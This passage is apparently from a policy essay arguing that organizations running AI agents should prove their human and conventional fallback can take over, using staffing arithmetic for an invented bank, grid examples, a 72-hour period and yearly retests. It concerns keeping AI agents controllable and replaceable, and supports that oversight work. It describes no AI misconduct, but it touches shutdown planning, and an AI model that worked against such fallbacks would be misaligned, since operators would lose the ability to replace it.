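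The main advantage of this requirement is that staff would have to show they can take over. Many plans assume that staff will "switch to manual", although nobody has tried it recently. Airline pilots already face a similar requirement, as they have to pass regular checks in a simulator. The requirement would also give managers a reason to keep enough trained people.

However, for some services, the operator should have to prove that the whole fallback works, including conventional automation, with people doing the part that the plan assigns to them, rather than test manual operation alone. The invented bank sends 20 payments a minute. If a person needs five minutes to check each one, the bank would need 100 people working at any moment, or 300 a day in three shifts. If a fixed-rule program handled 90% of the payments, the bank would need 30 people a day. On a grid, no number of people could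 replace the relays that disconnect a faulty line.

The 72-hour period is also arbitrary. It should depend on how long the organization would need to repair or replace its agents, and on how long its staff can keep going. After OpenAI's incident in July 2026, finding every affected system took more than a week. A hospital that relied on one supplier might need a fallback that lasts at least that long, though it could postpone more of its routine work.

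An organization could most easily prove that its fallback works before deployment, while staff would still be doing the work every day. Five years later, the experienced people may have left and the old program may no longer match the service. The organization should repeat the test every year, as Montana's original bill would have required for shutdown plans. If the fallback fails, the organization should reduce the agents' authority to what the fallback can cover until it passes. A bank whose fallback could handle only 12 payments a minute might let its agents send no more than that, or hire enough people to cover the other eight.
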